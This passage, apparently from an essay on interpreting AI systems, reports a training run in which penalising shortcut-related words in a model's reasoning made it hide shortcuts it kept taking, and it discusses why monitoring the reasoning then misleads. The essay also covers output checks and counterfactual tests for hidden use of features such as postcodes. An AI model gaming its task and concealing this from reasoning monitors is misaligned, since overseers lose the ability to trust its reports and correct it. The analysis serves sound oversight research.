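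The run was small and was not part of any production model. The results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while characteristics of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common.

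The figures also allow a rough estimate of how far to trust reasoning that mentions no shortcut. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 solutions took a shortcut at the start, and that the model never mentioned shortcuts when it took none. About 22 shortcuts would then have gone unmentioned, so of the 822 solutions with no shortcut mentioned, 2.7 per cent would have contained one. If shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, there would be 252 at the end, about 92 of them unmentioned. Of the 840 solutions with no shortcut mentioned, 11 per cent would then contain one, about four times the share at the start.

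Google compared this with a similar run done after it had hidden the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Peirce's idea of an index helps explain what went wrong. The amount of smoke over a town is a good sign of how many fires are burning, as long as little else affects it. If the town starts fining people for visible smoke, some will switch to cleaner fuel, and anyone judging by the smoke will count too few fires. In Google's run, the written reasoning likewise came to depend on the penalty as well as on the shortcuts. The reasoning was still worth reading, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But when it mentioned none, that was now much weaker evidence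 that it had taken none.

Because the shortcuts left traces in the solutions, Google could estimate how many went unmentioned. Afroogh and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results without making claims about its internals. Such checks work well when a flawed process produces flawed outputs.

Interpreting a model's output works less well when the model reaches an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way. A model that ranks job applicants partly by their postcode might still choose people whom any expert would have chosen, and give respectable reasons for each. Neither the choices nor the reasons would reveal that it had used postcodes. Someone could test for this by changing only the postcode on an application, or by suppressing the features that represent it, and then running the model again to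 see whether the ranking changes.
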